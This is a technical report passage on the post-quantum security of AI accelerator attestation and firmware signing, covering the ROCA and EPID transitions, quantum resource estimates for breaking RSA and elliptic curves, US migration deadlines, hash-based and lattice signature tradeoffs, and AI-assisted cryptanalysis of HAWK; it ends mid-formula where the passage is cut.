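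The new certificate can still make large-scale fraud harder. Without it, an attacker who breaks the maker's one certificate authority key can certify any number of invented GPUs. The new certificate forces the attacker to break a separate key for each GPU and use a real serial number, which may show up in a registry as being in two places at once. If the first machine able to break a key takes a day over each one, impersonating 10,000 GPUs will take it about 27 years, but this protection disappears as attacks become faster.

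GPU C can't run ML-DSA either, and its maker went out of business in 2032 without re-signing any certificates. By 2036 a forger can fake the whole certificate chain, so the GPU's signatures prove nothing about its identity. The buyer has to rely on physical inspection, purchase records and old attestation reports with post-quantum timestamps, though a timestamped report can't show that the GPU now for sale is the chip that signed it.

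| | Before 2035 | What it can still prove in 2036 | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU A | Enrols an ML-DSA key | That it has the key enrolled in 2031 | That its owner hasn't loaded forged firmware and copied the key |
| GPU B | Gets a post-quantum certificate for its old key | That the maker built a chip with this serial number and public key | That this chip is the one answering |
| GPU C | Nothing | Nothing by signature | Its identity or its firmware |

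If GPU A misses the deadline, it can still generate an ML-DSA key but needs another way to get that key certified. GPU B might recover with a stored symmetric secret, since HMAC needs far less memory than ML-DSA. GPU B's maker would then have to answer every verifier's query itself, because the chip can't run ML-DSA.

### The ROCA flaw of 2017

In 2017 researchers found that an Infineon routine for generating RSA keys left a pattern in them that let an attacker compute the private key from the public key. The flaw, named ROCA (Return of the Coppersmith Attack), affected only keys made with that routine, but their owners faced much the same task as if RSA itself had failed.

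At least one billion chips had the flaw, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). They included chips in passports, access cards, login tokens and TPMs. PCs from ten manufacturers tested as vulnerable, according to the Internet Society's *ROCA* (2017). Microsoft, Google, Lenovo, HP and Fujitsu issued patches. SecurityWeek reported that the flaw also affected a Gemalto smart card that the company had stopped selling but many organisations still used.

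Estonia had about 800,000 affected identity cards, which people used to sign documents and log in to public services. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 August 2017 | Researchers warn the authority |
| 25 October 2017 | The authority releases a software update |
| 3 November 2017 | The police suspend the certificates of 760,000 cards |
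| 8 December 2017 | About 330,000 cards have new certificates |
| 31 March 2018 | Last day to renew |
| 1 April 2018 | Date set for revoking the remaining certificates |

The update took 56 days to prepare. Five weeks after the suspension, about 43% of the suspended cards had new certificates. Cardholders could renew at home with a card reader or at a police service point. The police extended opening hours and set up temporary offices in shopping centres. The process took seven months from warning to final deadline.

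Estonia could repair the cards because it had already built a system for remote updates and because the cards' firmware contained several cryptographic libraries. The authority said the damage would have been much more severe without the extra libraries. Other countries revoked their certificates, but Estonia suspended its own, so cardholders could restore their cards by updating them. An accelerator registry could likewise suspend the certificates of chips that miss a first enrolment deadline, as long as the old algorithm is still sound.

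The attack needed powerful, expensive computers for each key, which gave Estonia time to act. A first quantum attack on elliptic curves might also be slow and costly, but makers shouldn't count on it. Renewing accelerators could well take longer than renewing the cards. Estonians who didn't renew lost access to services they used every day, but someone with smuggled GPUs may prefer not to enrol them at all.

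### The end of Intel's EPID attestation

Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) was Intel's system for letting a processor prove that it was genuine without revealing which processor it was. Millions of private keys could share one public key, so a verifier learned only that some member of the group had signed. Intel included EPID in its chipsets from 2008 and in its processors from 2011. Intel's *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security* (September 2016) reported more than 2.5 billion EPID credentials issued since 2008.

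SGX used EPID for attestation, and only Intel's online service could verify the reports. Intel shut that service down on 2 April 2025, 17 years after the first EPID chipsets. Nobody had broken the algorithm, but many of the products that used the service were past Intel's support period, and Intel chose to concentrate on newer ones.

Intel's replacement system uses ordinary elliptic-curve signatures and lets large customers run their own verification services, which many had asked for. It requires a processor with a feature called Flexible Launch Control. Intel designed the system for its Xeon E server processors, and some of those machines needed a BIOS update to turn the feature on. Intel's third-generation Xeon Scalable processors support only the new system. Customers therefore switched mainly by buying new hardware, over several years. In its *End of Life Announcement*, Intel said it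 had restricted developers' access to the old service from 29 September 2024, six months before the shutdown.

Processors that supported only EPID lost Intel's attestation service, even though they still ran and their keys were intact. Probably far fewer than 2.5 billion devices were affected, because that figure covers every use of EPID up to 2016, not just SGX. The processors that moved to the new system still rely on elliptic curves, so they will also need post-quantum keys to keep proving that they are genuine.

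## When RSA and elliptic-curve signatures stop being safe

A large enough quantum computer could work out an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from the public key. Peter Shor published the method in 1994. Nobody has built a machine that can run it on keys of the size chips use, but estimates of how large a machine is needed have fallen sharply since 2019.

### What Shor's algorithm does to a public key

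An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. Shor's algorithm finds them by looking for a repeating pattern.

Take N = 15 and multiply by 7 again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by 15. The results are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again. The pattern repeats every four steps and includes a 1, so 15 divides 7⁴ − 1 exactly. That number can be written as

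7⁴ − 1 = (7² − 1)(7² + 1) = 48 × 50.

The two prime factors of 15 are 3, the largest number that divides both 48 and 15, and 5, the largest number that divides both 50 and 15.

With a 2,048-bit N, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer stores data in *qubits*, which can represent a combination of many values at once, so it can calculate the remainders for a huge range of exponents in one pass. Measuring the result immediately would give just one remainder at random, so the algorithm first applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes most of the useless outcomes cancel out. An ordinary computer can then work out the length of the pattern from the measurement. If that length is unusable, the attacker tries again with a different starting number.

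An elliptic-curve public key is a point Q on a curve. The private key is a number d such that Q = dG, where G is a standard point that everyone knows and dG means G added to itself d times. The attacker uses the function

f(x, y) = xG + yQ.

Because Q = dG, increasing x by d and reducing y by 1 leaves the result unchanged. Finding this pattern reveals d. According to *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), one run of the algorithm is enough, whereas some of the smaller RSA designs need several.

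The mathematics behind Shor's algorithm is well established. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) presents its attacks on RSA-2048 and P-256, a common 256-bit curve, written by AI agents in a form that a computer proof checker can verify. Hash functions lack the kind of pattern the algorithm finds, so it can't recover a chip's unique device secret or turn a fused hash back into the original key.

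### Three keys worth forging

| Key | Where a forger finds the public half | What the forger can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip's identity key | The device certificate | Impersonate that chip | Each chip has a different key |
| The maker's authority key | The certificate chain | Certify chips that do not exist | A registry may know which serial numbers are real |
| The maker's firmware key | Any firmware release | Sign firmware that the boot ROM accepts | The forger needs a way to load it onto the chip |

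Suppose an exporter registers a GPU at a data centre in Singapore and then smuggles it elsewhere. An ordinary computer left in Singapore could answer the registry's timed location checks if it had the GPU's private key. Its replies would arrive quickly and carry a valid signature, so the registry would conclude that the GPU had not moved.

An attacker who wants to do this on a large scale would do better to target the authority key, because breaking that one key is enough. By one recent estimate, described below, breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take an hour. In *Where else does P-256 live?*, Hurst (2026) argues that a key is a more valuable target if it signs for more things and lasts longer, and puts a device maker's start-up key in the same class as a certificate authority's.

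The fused hash protects the firmware key only until the first release, because every release includes the full public key, which a forger can copy. A spare key is still protected if the maker has published only its hash. The maker could therefore keep a spare elliptic-curve key for one emergency release, but a forger could start working out the private key as soon as that release came out.

### Why signatures seemed less urgent than encryption

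Most early post-quantum work went into encryption, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later. If a customer sends medical records to a rented GPU in 2027 over a connection protected by elliptic curves, someone who saves the traffic may be able to read it in 2037. Changing the algorithm in 2032 would not protect those records, because the attacker already has the recording.

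Signatures do not have this problem. A customer who checks a GPU in 2027 wants to know whether it is genuine at that moment, and a signature forged in 2037 can't change the answer. Verifiers lose nothing by using the old algorithm as long as they stop accepting it before anyone breaks it. This is a good reason to replace encryption before signatures on systems whose software is easy to update.

It also helps explain why products are further ahead on encryption. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) summarises a review in which MITRE, a US research organisation, found that suppliers were already shipping post-quantum key exchange while signatures lagged behind.

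The argument fails for keys and algorithms fixed in a chip, because the owner can't replace them shortly before the break. The NSA, which is responsible for protecting the US government's most sensitive systems, makes the same exception in its press release of 2 December 2026 (NSA, 2026). It warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and tells organisations to give them priority.

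### How big the machine would have to be

Qubits make frequent errors, so a useful machine has to combine many *physical qubits* into each, much more reliable, *logical qubit*. Researchers therefore estimate the resources needed for an attack in two steps. They first count the logical qubits and the operations in the calculation, usually by counting *Toffoli gates*, a basic operation that takes a lot of hardware and time to perform reliably. They then work out how many physical qubits the calculation would need on a particular kind of hardware, and how long it would take.

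In 2019 Gidney and Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. They assumed a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its four neighbours and about one operation in a thousand fails. In May 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under one million qubits running for less than a week, under the same assumptions. The reduction in qubits came entirely from better algorithms and error correction.

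*Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (November 2026) shows that the algorithms are still improving. Using Gidney's hardware model, it estimates that one million qubits would break RSA-2048 in 2.66 days, compared with 3.10 days for the design it builds on. With 3.18 million qubits, the time would fall to 16.2 hours. Compared with the 2019 estimate, that is about a sixth of the qubits and twice the running time.

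Estimates below 100,000 qubits depend on more demanding hardware. Webster and colleagues' Pinnacle design would break RSA-2048 in a month with 98,000 qubits, according to *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026). Pinnacle needs each qubit to connect to ten others, including some that aren't nearby. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that Pinnacle's error-correcting codes have not been extensively simulated and lack efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors have occurred. The paper concludes that a larger machine with simpler connections is probably easier to build.

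A machine's speed matters as much as its size. The 98,000-qubit figure assumes that a round of error correction takes one microsecond. If a round takes a millisecond, another version of Webster and colleagues' design needs 1.1 million qubits and a year. Machines that use individual atoms as qubits tend to be slow at error correction, but they can move the atoms to connect any pair. The atomic-qubit paper puts the minimum at about 10,000 qubits. Its researchers expect little further reduction in that number and see shorter running times as the main improvement left to make.

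*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026) considers superconducting qubits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error. Breaking RSA-2048 would take about 23,000 of these qubits and 3.14 days. The paper assumes that the suppressed errors never occur, which is optimistic for a three-day calculation.

| Published | Key | Physical qubits | Time | Main hardware assumption |
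|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, four neighbours |
| May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Flat grid, four neighbours |
| Early 2026 | RSA-2048 | 98,000 | A month | Ten connections for each qubit |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 500,000 | Minutes | Flat grid, four neighbours |
| October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 23,000 | 3.14 days | One kind of error never occurs |
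| October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | At most 30,000 | 1 hour | One kind of error never occurs |
| November 2026 | RSA-2048 | 1 million | 2.66 days | Flat grid, four neighbours |

Quantum computers will probably break elliptic curves before RSA, because elliptic-curve keys are much shorter. Breaking a 256-bit curve on the cat-qubit machine takes up to 30% more qubits than breaking RSA-2048, but about one seventy-fifth of the time. This matters for accelerators because Caliptra and many other roots of trust use elliptic curves for identity.

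The calculation has also become much smaller. The best earlier design, from 2023, needed around 200 million Toffoli gates for one 256-bit key, according to *Optimized Point Addition Circuits*. The March 2026 cryptocurrency paper reduced this to 90 million on about 1,200 logical qubits. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited designs with 24.9 to 28.2 million gates on 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits, roughly an eightfold reduction in gates in three years. These papers mostly study secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses, but P-256 is the same size and should take about as many gates and qubits to attack.

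Longer keys would not delay an attack by much. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation*, give a formula for the number of logical qubits. For a curve of n bits, it is

5n + 4⌊log₂ n⌋ + a constant.

The result for 256 bits is 1,333 qubits, down from 2,124 in an earlier design. If the constant stays the same, P-384, the larger curve in Caliptra's identity certificates, needs about 1,970. The number of gates grows roughly with the cube of n, so P-384 would need about 3.4 times as many. Moving from RSA-2048 to RSA-4096 doubles the qubits and multiplies the gates by about eight in the 2019 design. Either change would make the attack enormously harder on an ordinary computer, but might delay a quantum attack by only a few years.

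### Machines in late 2026

*NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that no existing quantum computer can break these keys. According to an earlier headline from the same outlet, the Volta B1 machine has more than 4,400 qubits, but this does not prove it can break blockchain signatures.

The headline's caution is justified, because a qubit count without an error rate is a poor guide to how close an attack is. That machine's qubit count would be within a factor of three of the lowest estimate, but less than a hundredth of the half million in the design that the cryptocurrency paper considers more realistic. An attacker also needs qubits accurate enough for error correction to work, and has to keep the logical qubits running through tens of millions of operations. Some machines with thousands of qubits are built for other kinds of problem and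 can't run Shor's algorithm.

Forecasts vary widely. In *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, Coker (October 2026) reported warnings from Microsoft and others that a code-breaking quantum computer could arrive within five years. EconoTimes mentions forecasts of five to seven years, and one of 20 to 40 years from Adam Back, a cryptographer who works on Bitcoin. Some forecasters sell quantum computers or post-quantum products, and others have a stake in Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves. Estimates of the computing resources needed to break these signatures are better evidence than any forecast date, and they have only fallen since 2019.

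There may be public warning before real keys are broken. The cat-qubit paper proposes, as a milestone, solving a smaller problem: a 512-bit version of the older kind of discrete logarithm, which would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes. If a laboratory did this, verifiers could bring their cut-off dates forward, but it would be too late to change the ROM in chips already sold.

### The official deadlines

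Three sets of US rules now give dates for ending the use of RSA and elliptic curves, and they bind different people.

NIST set the most general deadlines in Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (IR 8547), whose final version it published on 27 October 2026. NIST will *deprecate* RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2030, meaning that people may still use them at their own risk, and *disallow* them after 2035.

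The final version of NIST IR 8547 deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). The draft, Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024), would have deprecated only keys with 112 bits of security, such as RSA-2048, after 2030. Stronger keys, including P-256 and P-384, would have remained fully acceptable until the end of 2035. An accelerator with a P-384 identity therefore loses five years of full approval. The change makes sense technically, since a longer key does so little against Shor's algorithm. Many web pages still describe the draft rules, including Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

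IR 8547 is a plan for NIST's own standards, which federal agencies have to follow for systems outside national security. Private companies can treat it as advice, but it could still affect chip owners indirectly. If the US export-control agency ran the chip registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the registry would presumably be a federal system, and after 2035 it could not rely on elliptic-curve signatures from anyone's chips.

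Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed on 22 June 2026, sets earlier deadlines for the most important federal systems. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), the text of the order, requires "high value assets" and "high impact systems", other than national security systems, to use post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. The extra year for signatures fits the usual view that encryption is more urgent. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the order as moving the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but the order's text is narrower.

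The order may also affect suppliers. The council that writes federal purchasing rules has 180 days, until 19 December 2026, to propose that certain contractors follow NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. This would be only a proposal, and its final wording will determine which cloud companies and chip makers it covers. The order also requires guidance by March 2027 on a *cryptographic bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of the cryptography in a product. For an accelerator, a good list would show which algorithm the boot ROM uses, which buyers often can't find out today.

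NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0) is the strictest of the three. It applies to national security systems, which handle military, intelligence and classified work, and to the vendors that supply them. Products newly bought for these systems from 1 January 2027 must use quantum-resistant algorithms. NSA set earlier deadlines for software and firmware signing when it announced the suite in 2022. Vendors were to support and prefer the new algorithms by 2025 and use only those by 2030.

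| Rule | Whom it binds | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| NIST IR 8547 | Federal agencies, through NIST's standards, outside national security systems | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| Executive Order 14412 | Federal high value assets and high impact systems, outside national security systems | Key establishment by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
| Contractor rule under the order | Certain federal contractors, if the rule is adopted | End of 2030 |
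| CNSA 2.0 | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | New purchases from 1 January 2027, firmware signing exclusively by 2030 |

A maker that wants to sell the same accelerator to cloud companies and defence customers will have to meet the strictest date. Since a year can pass between freezing a ROM and delivering the chip, the ROM in an accelerator sold in January 2027 may date from January 2026 or earlier. Some makers will therefore miss the purchasing deadline because they have already frozen a ROM that doesn't comply.

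All these dates could become earlier. According to Hurst, NIST said on 3 December 2026 that a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms was coming soon, and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration. But the Government Accountability Office reported in October that none of 24 large agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory steps it examined, according to EconoTimes.

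### The warnings of December 2026

NSA's press release accompanied an advisory, *Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum*. The agency told owners of national security systems to list the cryptography they depend on, including how their equipment checks firmware, and to plan any necessary hardware replacements. It also asked them to choose systems with enough memory and processing power for future algorithms. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) highlights the warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

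AI and the older concern about quantum computers prompted the advisory. NSA said leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Otto connects this with Anthropic's results on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, the main algorithm NSA wants people to move to.

In a joint statement with CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and the White House's cyber director, NSA said that the recent advances do not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) makes clear that this refers to advances in AI and is not a forecast about quantum computers. The statement is consistent with the advisory, because an attack that is years away can still matter for a chip bought now. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly asked organisations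 with sensitive or complex systems to speed up, while recommending a "measured approach" for most users.

The treatment of P-256 is harder to interpret. According to Hurst, NSA's advisory accepts P-384 and P-521 for now but omits P-256. The omission alone is weak evidence of a new problem, since NSA's previous suite for national security systems already required P-384. But a day later, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities with P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. That gives websites about 15 weeks to prepare, starting in a month when many companies avoid making changes.

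Neither Google nor NSA has publicly explained why it treats P-256 differently. Hurst infers that there may be an attack but an expensive one, because Google is removing authority keys but not the keys of individual websites. That is plausible, but it is a guess based on one company's behaviour. Nobody outside these organisations can say whether such an attack would also work on P-384. Makers designing new chips have little reason to choose P-256 for anything that must last, and owners should find out where their hardware already uses it. TPMs, for example, commonly use P-256 for their endorsement keys.

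Google can act this quickly because of three conditions Hurst describes: each browser decides which authorities it trusts, website certificates expire and renew within months, and every browser already accepts the alternatives. At most the first holds for accelerators, so a verifier that refused P-256 tomorrow would reject many genuine chips.

### When a 2027 chip is already late

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for encrypted data, comparing how long the data must stay secret and how long migration takes with the time left before a quantum attack. A version for chips is

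M + S > B.

M is the number of years until the maker stops selling chips with the old algorithm, S is the number of years the last of those chips stays in use, and B is the number of years until someone breaks the algorithm. If M + S > B, some chips will still rely on the algorithm after someone breaks it, and the maker is already late in replacing it.

Suppose a maker launches an accelerator in January 2027 whose boot ROM verifies firmware only with elliptic-curve signatures. It sells the model for three years, until a successor with a post-quantum ROM is ready, and each chip works for ten years. M is 3 and S is 10, so the maker has migrated too late if someone can break these signatures before January 2040, 13 years after launch.

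| Break in January | B | Years exposed, chip sold in January 2027 | Years exposed, chip sold in January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 2033 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 2035 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 2038 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| 2042 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The last chips sold are the worst affected, although buyers will probably think of them as newer and safer. If each chip worked for only five years, the maker would be late only if the break came before January 2035. A longer migration moves that date later. EconoTimes reports that NIST expects adoption across all deployed technology to take 10 to 20 years. If M is 10 and chips last ten years, even a break in 2046 would come too early.

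The same test works for a legal deadline, which is easier to predict than a scientific one. A federal verifier that has to follow NIST's standards can't use elliptic curves from 1 January 2036, so B is 9. The chip sold in January 2027 would outlast that deadline by a year and the one sold in January 2030 by four years, even if nobody ever built a large quantum computer.

Identity keys can be less exposed than the table suggests on chips that can enrol an ML-DSA key before the break. If the maker released the firmware for this in January 2029 and took three years to enrol the fleet, it would finish in January 2032, a year before a break in 2033. The firmware check in ROM would still be exposed for four years on the oldest chips and seven on the newest, so an owner could use forged firmware to copy the new key.

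A maker that believes Back's forecast of 20 to 40 years could reasonably conclude that a quantum computer won't affect a chip launched in 2027, but it stands to lose much more by wrongly leaving out a post-quantum check than by adding one it doesn't need. An unneeded check uses some ROM space and engineering time, whereas a maker that leaves the check out can't repair any of the chips it has sold if the quantum computer comes in 2033.

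## Choosing a post-quantum signature for hardware

A chipmaker that wants a post-quantum check in its next chip can use either ML-DSA, which depends on structured lattices, or LMS or SLH-DSA, which depend only on hash functions. The hash-based schemes are more likely to stay secure over a decade, but a chip that signs thousands of attestation reports can't easily use them.

### How ML-DSA signs and verifies

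Suppose a secret list of numbers s satisfies t = As, where A is a public table of numbers. Anyone who knows A and t can find s with the elimination method taught in school. If each number in t contains a small unknown error, elimination fails because its steps combine the errors until they are too large to recover s. Cryptographers call this problem *learning with errors*. It is closely related to finding a particular point in a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

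ML-DSA does this with polynomials instead of single numbers. Each polynomial has 256 coefficients, which are whole numbers modulo q = 8,380,417. After every multiplication, the algorithm replaces X²⁵⁶ with −1, so the product again has 256 coefficients. Mathematicians call such a system a *ring*, and 256 is its degree. In ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, the table A has eight rows and seven columns of polynomials. The key pair comes from

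t = As₁ + s₂,

where the secrets s₁ and s₂ have only coefficients between −2 and 2. The public key contains a shortened form of t and a 32-byte seed from which anyone can regenerate A.

To sign a message, the chip does the following:

1. It picks a random mask y, whose coefficients range up to about 524,288 in either direction.
2. It computes Ay and keeps only the high-order part of each coefficient. Call this w₁.
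3. It hashes the message together with w₁ to get a challenge c, a polynomial with 60 coefficients equal to 1 or −1 and the rest equal to 0.
4. It computes z = y + cs₁.
5. It checks that no coefficient of z is too large, and that subtracting cs₂ from Ay would leave the high-order part unchanged. If either check fails, it returns to step 1 with a new mask.
6. It outputs c, z and a short hint that makes up for the missing part of t.

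The verifier knows A and t, so it can compute

Az − ct = A(y + cs₁) − c(As₁ + s₂) = Ay − cs₂.

The coefficients of cs₂ are never larger than 120, and the chip has already checked that they don't affect the high-order part, so the verifier can recover w₁. It hashes w₁ with the message, compares the result with c and checks that z is small. A forger can't start from a convenient c, because the hash fixes c only after the forger has chosen w₁. The forger would then have to solve a lattice problem to find a small z that fits.

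The restarts in step 5 protect the secret. If one coefficient of cs₁ is 100, the matching coefficient of z could be as high as 524,388, which would be impossible if the coefficient of cs₁ were 0 or negative. Someone who collected many signatures could learn s₁ from these extreme values, so the chip accepts only values below 524,168, which every possible secret produces equally often. Each of the 1,792 coefficients in z has about a 1 in 4,400 chance of falling outside the limit, so all of them pass 66% of the time. The second check passes 39% of the time. Both pass in about 26% of attempts, which is why signing takes 3.9 attempts on average.

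The ring also makes ML-DSA small enough for a chip. Each polynomial in A stands for a block of 256 × 256 numbers, so A needs 14,336 numbers instead of 3.7 million, or 57 KB instead of 14.7 MB at four bytes each. A scheme built on unstructured lattices would need the larger matrix, but it would give attackers no regularity to exploit.

### LMS, a tree of one-time keys

LMS, the Leighton–Micali signature scheme, is built from keys that can each sign only one message. In a version suited to firmware, all hashes are 24 bytes long. The signer picks a secret value x, hashes it 15 times, and publishes the result, H¹⁵(x). To sign a digit d between 0 and 15, the signer releases Hᵈ(x). The verifier hashes this another 15 − d times and checks that the result matches the public value.

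Anyone who sees H⁵(x) can hash it once more and claim the signer signed a 6. LMS prevents this with a checksum, the sum of 15 − d over all the digits. Raising a digit lowers the checksum, so the forger would also have to lower at least one checksum digit, which means reversing a hash. A 24-byte message hash has 48 digits and its checksum has three, so each one-time key has 51 hash chains.

A tree then combines 2¹⁵ = 32,768 one-time keys into a single public key. The signer hashes the one-time public keys in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues for 15 levels until one hash, the root, remains. A signature contains the 51 released values, which take 1,224 bytes, and the 15 neighbouring hashes needed to compute the root from the one-time key used, which take another 360. A random value and some labels bring the total to 1,620 bytes. The verifier needs fewer than 800 hash computations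 to check a signature.

The signer must never use a one-time key twice. If it signs a 9 on a chain for one message and a 3 for another, a forger can compute every value on that chain from 3 to 15. If the forger can do this on many chains, including those of the checksum, they can search for a third message whose digits they can all sign. So the signer must record each key as used before releasing the signature. Restoring a signing machine from yesterday's backup would be enough to cause reuse. NIST's rules for LMS therefore require the keys to stay inside a hardware module that can't export them.

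### SLH-DSA, which keeps no record

SLH-DSA has so many keys that a signer can pick one at random. SLH-DSA-SHA2-256s, the more compact of the two strongest SHA-2 versions, has 2⁶⁴ positions, and a hash of the message and a secret value selects one of them. Nobody could build a tree that large, so the scheme uses eight layers of smaller trees, and one-time keys in each tree sign the roots of the trees below it. The signer regenerates from its seed only the eight trees on the path to the position it needs. Each position at the bottom holds a *few-time key*, which remains secure after signing several messages, so an occasional repeat is harmless.

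Without a record, the signer must do far more computation and produce much larger signatures. The standard's parameters imply roughly three million hash computations to sign and about 4,400 to verify.

### Sizes

The figures below, in bytes, follow NIST's final standards: FIPS 204 for ML-DSA, SP 800-208 for LMS and FIPS 205 for SLH-DSA.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Private seed | Signatures per key |
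|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 (elliptic curve) | 96 | 96 | 48 (the private key itself) | No practical limit |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 32 | No practical limit |
| LMS, 24-byte hashes, 15 levels, four-bit digits | 48 | 1,620 | 24, plus an identifier and the record of used keys | 32,768 |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 48 | No practical limit |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-256s | 64 | 29,792 | 96 | No practical limit |

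Dilithium, the competition entry that became ML-DSA, has a 4,595-byte signature at its highest security level, and slides from before August 2024 often give that size for ML-DSA. NIST lengthened one of the hashes by 32 bytes and made other changes, so a boot ROM built for Dilithium would reject valid ML-DSA signatures. OpenTitan's first chips have the same problem with SLH-DSA.

### Firmware and attestation need different signatures

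A maker signs firmware rarely and in a controlled place. One that releases firmware every month for each of ten chip models makes 1,800 signatures in 15 years, about a twentieth of what one LMS tree allows. It can maintain a guarded signing machine with a reliable record of used keys. The chip only has to verify signatures, which takes little code beyond the hash function that the ROM already needs for measuring firmware. In 2022, NSA included LMS, but not SLH-DSA, in its suite for signing firmware, which is one reason to choose LMS if the maker sells to defence customers. SLH-DSA is the better choice for a maker that doesn't trust itself to keep the record.

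The chip's own signatures are a much worse fit for LMS. A GPU that attested once a minute would use up 32,768 one-time keys in 23 days. A larger tree would last longer, but the GPU would still have to keep a record of which keys it had used. If that record were in ordinary flash memory, the server's owner could restore an old copy and make the GPU reuse a key. A fuse counter can't go backwards but would need a fuse for every signature.

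SLH-DSA does not need the record, but a chip that took one microsecond per hash would spend about three seconds on each signature and then have to send 30 KB. ML-DSA takes a fraction of a second and has no practical limit on the number of signatures. It is the only one of the three standards that is practical for routine attestation.

The maker's root certificate authority signs only a handful of certificates in 20 years, so a hash-based key suits it well. The authority that certifies individual chips may need millions of signatures, and an LMS tree with the maximum 25 levels can produce 33.5 million. But everyone who checks a chip has to download these signatures and support the algorithm, which favours ML-DSA for the certificates below the root.

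### HAWK and the pace of new attacks

A signature that resists Shor's algorithm can still be broken by a new mathematical attack, and AI systems have begun to find such attacks. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by the AI company Anthropic on 28 July 2026, describes one on HAWK, a lattice signature then in the third round of a NIST competition. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, using about $100,000 worth of computing. The one researcher who guided it had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattice cryptography.

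HAWK relies on the difficulty of matching two descriptions of the same lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice if it was easy to find, but they did not know whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry until Mythos found one. For the smallest size, HAWK-256, this reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The larger sizes remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its intended strength, which would weaken its main attraction, compactness.

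Anthropic says the attack is specific to HAWK and does not affect other NIST candidates or lattice cryptography in general. ML-DSA is based on a different problem, so the break is only indirect evidence about its safety. But the break does weaken the common argument that a new scheme can be trusted because experts have already reviewed it. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Another candidate, SIKE, reached a late stage of NIST's earlier competition before researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop.

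ML-DSA has a longer record, since its designers published it as Dilithium in 2017. But the ROM in the earlier example, frozen in January 2027, needs an algorithm that stays secure for 14 years, which is longer than anyone has studied ML-DSA. AI systems will probably examine it more closely in those years than people did in the first ten. If ML-DSA survives, that will be strong evidence for it, but too late to influence the choice of algorithm for a ROM frozen in 2027.

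### Anthropic's results of 30 November 2026

The second warning concerns ML-DSA directly. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on *module lattices*, the structured lattices that ML-DSA uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), published its own review the same day. Several of its members had received the results two weeks earlier.

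CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

n^(poly(k) · log n).

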